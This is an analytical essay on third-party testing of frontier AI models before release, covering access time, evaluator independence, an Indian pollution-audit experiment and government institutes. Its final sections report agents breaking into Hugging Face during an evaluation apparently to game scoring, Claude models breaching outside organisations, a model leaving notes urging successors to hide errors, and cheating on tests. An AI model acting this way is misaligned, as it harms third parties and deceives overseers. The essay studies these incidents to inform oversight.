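| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Individual red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
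| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
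| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The cases from 2023 and 2024 are hard to compare with later ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited individual experts to probe the model and comment on it, which is different from giving an organisation time to run its own tests.

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, complained that the companies were hardly using outside evaluators. METR's list of its evaluations supports his complaint. It has an entry for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and then nothing until August 2024, when METR reported on GPT-4o almost three months after that model's release. But OpenAI did have outside red-teamers working on GPT-4o from early March 2024, and Google gave outside groups black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

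Access became more formal in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. METR had two to three weeks with o3, but said that it had worked quickly and with simple harnesses, and that more effort would probably have raised the model's scores.

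Testing time has grown in some cases and shrunk in others. METR had about a week for most models up to February 2025, and two to three weeks for most of those after that. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week in late 2025 to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. These are only a few cases, and the time available for testing is shorter than the access period because testers also need to connect their software and write up the results.

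Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Giving none was better than publishing a reassuring result from tests it did not trust, but it left Anthropic without Apollo's opinion on that model.

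METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 in more detail. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. The model access resembles AL1, but some of the information OpenAI shared goes beyond it. METR did not state how long it had to test the model.

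It did so for Claude Opus 5.5 three months later. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, ran five tasks and described its evaluation as preliminary. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, a minimum that Charnock and colleagues took from the European Union's code of practice. Among the cases in the table where an organisation's period of access is known, only GPT-5 comes close to that minimum. METR received its first version of that model four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on its evaluation.

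A short access period is most useful to testers who already have suitable tests. UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time UK AISI ran the test. If UK AISI had started building it only after receiving the model, a few weeks of access would have been far too short. Testers may also have no test ready for an ability that nobody expected a new model to have.

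### Why the time is short

Developers compete to release the best model, and a rival may get ahead during each week of testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Twenty business days is four weeks, more than a third of that interval. If a developer had to wait for outside testers to finish before every release, it would have to either release less often or give them its models much earlier.

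Giving outside testers a model earlier also has a drawback, because developers often keep changing it until shortly before release. Testers who start four weeks early may evaluate a different version from the one customers get. Apollo's two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were only two days apart.

Developers also worry about leaks and misuse. Log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and full access to the model's internals could help someone reconstruct its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. A dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards to plan a real cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of working jailbreaks.

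Developers' fear of leaks affects what testers can publish as well as what they can see. METR received unusually deep access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

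Finally, outside testing takes staff time. Someone at the company has to negotiate the terms, set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the testers. The people who know how to do this are often the ones the company needs for its own tests before a release.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can solve most of these problems with methods that other industries already use. Testers can work through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's computers, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Their accounts can expire automatically, and the developer can log what they do. Standard terms would reduce negotiation, and a single contact person at the company could coordinate the work. They therefore consider AL2 clearly within reach today.

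They are probably right about AL2, since companies have already provided most of its elements to someone. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and explained how the filters worked and where they were weak. The case for AL3 is less certain because some of the tools that would let outsiders study a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use. These measures also do little about competition. A company can prevent leaks and pay for more staff, but its rivals will still release models while it waits.

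Developers reply that looking only at the last few days before a release is misleading, because testing runs throughout development and outsiders often receive early versions. In response to the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster and that the early versions it tested were practically the same as the models it released. Before GPT-5's release, Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks testing several versions of the model. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is much less independent of OpenAI than METR is.

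The reply holds better for some tests than for others. Finding a dangerous ability in an early version is important because later training is unlikely to remove it. Failing to find one is weaker evidence about the final model. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested could not break through its simulated industrial network, but a newer version could. Tests of safeguards depend even more on having the final version, because a developer can change a filter or a refusal rule overnight.

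As a practical compromise, the developer could share early versions so that testers can do the long work of building and adjusting tests, then reserve a fixed period for them to repeat the most important tests on the final model. This would delay a release by days instead of weeks. It would work only if the developer stopped changing the model during that period or told the testers what it had changed.

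### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, UK AISI was testing models before release under voluntary agreements. It had no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it that power, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The voluntary arrangement had worked for nearly three years, and UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

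Anthropic then withheld a model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It said only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen this. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute's trusted relationships still let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

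On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This policy need not conflict with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, as US agencies may have tested the model first.

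A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, while the government played down its importance, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that UK AISI should take a leading role in AI safety.

The American reason has some force for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first people to get it have a head start in repairing or exploiting those flaws. The reason is much weaker for a model about to go on sale worldwide. Any attacker who can pay for an account will soon have it, so keeping it from a friendly government's testers for a few weeks protects little and removes a chance to find faults in the safeguards.

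The order of testing matters because testers have so little time. When UK AISI has three to eight days with a model, even a brief American review could use up the whole period unless the developer postpones the release. UK AISI could then test only the public version, which has safeguards in place and limits on requests. Those limits may leave testers with too few results to be statistically meaningful. METR has evaluated several Chinese models after release without the companies' involvement, but it did not need permission because the developers had published the weights.

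On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the UK early access. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model does not by itself confirm the reversal. British ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1,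 so it is hard to say how much testing the dispute prevented.

Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives talk and had secured the breakthrough. He said he was very confident that UK AISI could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how durable the agreement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

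UK AISI is not asking for the power to compel access. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it published on the day of Narayan's announcement, says that UK AISI wants to help the industry agree on good practice and does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. Good relations have given it access to models and safeguards that a hostile inspector might have struggled to get. Even a British law requiring access might not have settled the September dispute, because American companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

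## Why should evaluations be independent, and is independence enough?

UK AISI and private evaluators can test unreleased models only when developers agree to share them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies also hold most of the information an evaluation needs. They therefore largely decide what to assess, who does the tests, who pays, what to publish and how to interpret the results. Even a developer that makes all of these decisions honestly can judge its own model too favourably.

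### How self-assessment can mislead without fraud

The developer chooses which tests to run, and people tend to test for the faults they expect. OpenAI ran real checks on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and most gave good results, but none measured sycophancy.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into testing a model for dangerous abilities. A low score lets the company release the model without expensive safeguards, so its staff have little reason to spend another week trying to raise the score. If the score is high, they have a strong incentive to look for a mistake in the test. This biases the results toward lower scores, even when everyone is honest.

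The developer also sets the threshold for concern. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded the leading companies on safety and gave none more than a C+. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments and were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as the old one being vague, but it finds such reasons more easily when a new model is about to cross the threshold.

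The choice of when to stop testing can also bias the result. Suppose a model's safeguards are slightly too weak and have a 30 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. The developer makes a small change that has no effect, tests again, and repeats this until the safeguards pass. The chance of at least one pass within five rounds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. The developer was honestly trying to fix the model each time, but anyone who sees only the last result will think the safeguards are better than they are.

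Finally, the developer decides what to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their tests of chemical and biological risks in spring 2025. The reports were among the most detailed available, yet each included useful details that the others left out, so someone reading only one could not have known what was missing.

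A developer's own tests are still useful. OpenAI's tests led it to place GPT-6 Astra in its highest risk category and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, both against its commercial interest. But outsiders cannot easily tell a careful self-assessment from a careless one, so a developer with a safe model has trouble proving that it is safe.

Publishing more would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Someone outside the company therefore has to see them and report a conclusion that others can trust.

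The value of an outside evaluation depends on how independent the evaluator is. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes evaluation by the developer, by a contractor and by an independent third party. Independent evaluators have no conflict of interest. There are also far more of them, they bring knowledge the company lacks, and they can respond quickly when a problem emerges. Most outside testing before release is not fully independent by this standard, because the developer invites the tester and sets the terms. GAO's covert tests of public chatbots, by contrast, were fully independent.

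### How far the agreement goes

Hardly anyone in the field defends leaving evaluation to the developer alone. At Bletchley in 2023, governments and companies accepted a role for outside testing. Many developers now say in their safety frameworks that they use third-party evaluations where appropriate, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and European and Illinois rules refer to them too. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says external evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure risk effectively. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a document at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported.

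These statements leave open who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who controls what it publishes and who must act on what it finds. In most cases the developer still has all four roles. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement where evaluators could publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it. The company also wrote its own summary of their main findings.

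Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio, for example, agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days, a quarter of the time often needed under the evaluators' own standard, but got only four. An evaluator that complains too loudly risks being denied access to the next model.

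### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, provides unusually direct evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its emissions and reports to both the plant and the regulator.

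The system had safeguards against this conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

Auditors and plants said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, although a thorough audit cost an estimated 20,000 to 40,000, according to the researchers' report for policymakers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). At the lower prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports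 at a profit.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half in the ordinary system and randomly selected the rest for a reformed one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
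- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate third received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

In 29 percent of cases under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 percent of reported readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but re-checks found only 19 percent in that range.

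The reform made auditors 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked in both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the new one, where their income did not depend on the plant they audited. The reform had therefore not simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

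A related trial doubled government inspections of plants from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited the plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. Duflo and colleagues suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

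### What carries over to AI

AI developers have the same kind of influence over their evaluators that the plants had over their auditors, although the reward is often access instead of money. The experiment also shows that conflicts of interest depend less on character than on circumstances. Even an evaluator with an excellent reputation can slant its conclusions if the company it evaluates decides whether it gets more work.

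Gujarat had already required auditors to hold professional qualifications, limited their repeat business and threatened them with loss of certification, but these measures failed while the plants still chose and paid their auditors. AI policy could repeat this mistake, because accreditation and disclosure are easier to introduce than a new way of paying evaluators.

The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Some Gujarat auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost. AI evaluators are more likely to soften a conclusion or put off an awkward question than to do that, and METR and UK AISI publish results that embarrass developers, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating.

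Re-checks are also harder in AI. A second reading of a chimney's emissions comes close to the true answer, but no instrument measures what a model can do at its best. Paying evaluators for accuracy would require knowing the right answer, and paying them per fault would bias them toward reporting too many. Re-checks would work for narrower claims. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of a model, or check whether a jailbreak still works after the developer says it has fixed the problem.

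It is also harder to assign AI evaluators at random than it was for the researchers in Gujarat to assign auditors. There are only a few leading developers, and evaluators specialise, so a team that tests a model's knowledge of viruses cannot replace one that looks for deception. But random assignment mattered mainly because it stopped industrial plants from replacing auditors who reported bad results. An outside body that chose among qualified evaluators in each field would give much the same protection.

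*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a body of this kind. Each leading company would pay into a common fund, for example 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to roughly 10 to 50 million dollars per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who worked with a single company. This closely resembles Gujarat's central pool. The plan's weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying if the fund kept choosing assessors they disliked.

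### The evaluators' conditions

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter that more than 100 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several companies had just called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with access like that of its employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what would make their findings credible:

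- The developer must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
- The developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact text only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
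- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues if their findings are unflattering.
- They get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The conditions are stricter about publication than about money. A developer could still pay its evaluator a flat fee and hire a different one the following year, which gives the evaluator a reason to report favorably. The letter calls for protected funding to prevent this, but does not specify who should provide it.

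Brundage and colleagues had made a more detailed proposal in January. They want auditors to check a developer's claims about safety and security and to examine the company as a whole, including how it uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. An auditor who looks only at a model can miss dangers that come from how the company runs it.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors get more confidential information and a wider view of the company. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet audit at either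 of the top two levels.

Brundage and colleagues would keep auditors independent by requiring them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions, and an audit would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

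The proposal also discusses the risks of having the audited company pay, and possible alternatives, which it says need urgent exploration. The results from Gujarat support that urgency. Several of its many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the audits. They know the practical problems better than most, but they would benefit from demand for audits.

### Money, offices and marriages

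METR is close to independent in its funding but falls well short in its right to publish. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR reported that it also shares a research centre with some AI company staff. People who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

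OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR described an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential information, and said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

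METR deserves credit for saying this. Its account suggests the review did no harm in this case, but the arrangement still fails the AI Evaluator Forum's test of full editorial control. Readers also cannot judge the effect of such a right from published posts, because they would never see a post that a company had blocked.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a more familiar problem, a possible conflict of interest. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would provide embedded evaluators, the first partnership of this type in the field. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. If that business is significant, the partnership does not meet the first of the conditions that the evaluators published within days of the announcement.

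In a well-known precedent, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and, as Koivula and Tlaie recount, ignored signs of fraud. Accenture has more to lose from a bad finding than a firm with no other business with Anthropic, though it may well do honest work. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may also own shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to get a job there later.

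Charitable funding avoids direct payment by AI companies but can still depend on the industry. Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the funder's next wave of money, about $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. An evaluator's budget might then depend on the success of the companies it examines. This dependence is much weaker than that created by a fee, because no company could use it to punish a particular finding, but it could matter if most evaluators relied on the same source.

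### Objections to outside evaluators

Developers know their models best, because they trained them and have the tools and computing power to study them. Some officials doubt that outsiders are the right people to evaluate these models. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. That expertise is a good reason for developers to do most of the testing and to help outsiders do theirs, but it doesn't follow that developers should be the only judges of the results. Investors want a company's accounts audited even though the company knows them better than its auditor does.

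A shortage of evaluators is harder to overcome. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. Waiting periods and disclosure are more realistic, and academics and government agencies can also do some of the work.

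Outside evaluators can have close personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

Critics also object that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, whose members have long worried about disasters caused by AI. If these ties affect evaluators' work, they would probably make them too quick to see danger, whereas commercial ties would make them too slow. Since the two biases won't reliably cancel out, it is better to use evaluators with different backgrounds and funders and to publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum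 recommends.

The alternatives also have problems. Firms such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and are less likely to share the movement's outlook, but some may want to sell other services to developers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rival laboratories have the expertise and no reason to be lenient, but they have a reason to exaggerate faults, and a developer is unlikely to show its secrets to a competitor.

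### CAISSI and the White House

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money and can use classified knowledge of threats, but it depends on politicians. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has changed its name twice in less than two years. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the first change, in June 2025, removed the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's main tasks stayed much the same.

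On 8 November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

CAISI was already weak. A new director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

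Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding, and an informal reporting line does not prove interference. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell if its conclusions change. Publishing regularly would protect its credibility more than its place in the government hierarchy would.

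UK AISI is better funded and still publishes, but American officials disrupted its access to models for a time in autumn 2026. Government and private evaluators are vulnerable to different kinds of pressure, so having both is safer than relying on one.

### Who acts on the findings?

An independent evaluator can find a serious fault but be unable to make anyone fix it, or to confirm that a fix works. In April 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from testing the final version.

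OpenAI said that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Some outsiders had therefore examined the repair, but OpenAI had organised their work and announced the result. The institute that had found the flaw could not confirm this result. Transformer acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, but objected that the public had only the company's word that the safeguards worked.

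UK AISI's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol gives some reason to want more than that, because specialists still found new attacks on the model after the known ones were blocked. OpenAI also did not have to wait for UK AISI's verdict before releasing GPT-5.5.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 of them as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

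Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

This does not prove that the companies ignored 154 warnings. A company might fix a flaw without saying who found it, or keep a repair quiet to avoid helping attackers. It might also address the flaw when training its next model, without publicly linking the two. Some findings may concern models the company was about to replace, and the company may have considered others mistaken. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of what response would have been proportionate.

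The measure can also err in the companies' favour, because a documented repair counts as a response whether or not it works. OpenAI, for example, publicly described its changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI's finding, which seems to be the kind of response the study looked for.

The study does show how little the public can check. If companies did act on most of the findings, they could demonstrate it with a simple list of each finding, its date and what they did about it, leaving out details useful to attackers. Governments did not fill the gap either. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. (Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he was already on record as wanting stronger outside evaluation.)

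In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution because they expected a regulator to read the more accurate reports and punish the worst offenders. An AI developer that receives a bad report, by contrast, usually faces only embarrassment, and only if the evaluator is allowed to publish it. Belfer Center researchers, who compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

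A modest version of such a procedure would require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date and let the evaluator who reported it test the fix. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to correct the configuration problem and give UK AISI time to try again before release. The original attack took six hours to develop, so a few days might have been enough for a useful check.

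## What can go wrong before a model is released?

A developer may use a model in its own work and in tests for months before outside evaluators get it, and the model can do harm in either setting. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final version could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

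### What unreleased models do inside a company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of AI research. An agent that helps with research needs permission to change code, run programs and sometimes use the internet, so it can cause damage by itself, whereas a chatbot usually does harm only if a person acts on its answer.

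An unreleased model can also influence the models that follow it. Apollo gives the example of a model with unintended goals that tries to corrupt its successor. OpenAI saw a small step in this direction while training GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outside tester who received only the finished model would probably never have seen those instructions.

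The danger before release depends on the company as well as the model. The company has to monitor its AI agents, limit what they can access and respond to alarms. Outside evaluators cannot check these safeguards just by prompting the model. Nor can they see how the model behaved during ordinary work, when there were fewer signs of a test.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a model's hacking ability is itself risky, because testers often run the model without its safeguards. They then depend on the barrier between the test and the outside world, and such barriers failed several times in 2026.

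Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the evaluation they were undergoing. They got past limits on their internet access and reached the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. A tendency similar to reward hacking led to the attack.

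A test can warn a developer only if somebody is watching it closely enough. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The test worked in the sense that OpenAI learned before release that its agents could attack a real company. But it learned this through an attack that harmed Hugging Face, so the objection to using release as a test applies equally to a test the developer cannot contain.

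About 500 agents did not join the attack, so a smaller test might have found nothing. An agent working alone might never have started an attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, admitted that researchers lack good ways to oversee many agents working together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Most evaluations that developers report for new models still test one agent at a time.

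Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public did not hear about the earliest evaluations for about three months. A badly configured benchmark usually gives a wrong score that the developer can correct later, but these evaluations affected organisations outside the company.

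Outside testers can make the same mistakes. OpenAI reported that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI blamed the test settings and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers use the same tester, one error can affect them all.

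Outside testing adds risk because each new evaluator is another group running a powerful model without its usual safeguards. Evaluators therefore need secure test environments as well as independence. Few of them can spend five months on a single cyber range, as UK AISI did.

UK AISI has also published figures that suggest how often models go beyond their instructions. Of 122 runs, 10 contained unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. That is about 8 percent of runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent. An unsanctioned action need not be harmful. But at 8 percent, and if runs are independent, a tester who did 50 similar runs would have about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one such action. Testers should therefore expect models to exceed their instructions and build the barrier to contain them when they do.

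### METR's Frontier Risk Report

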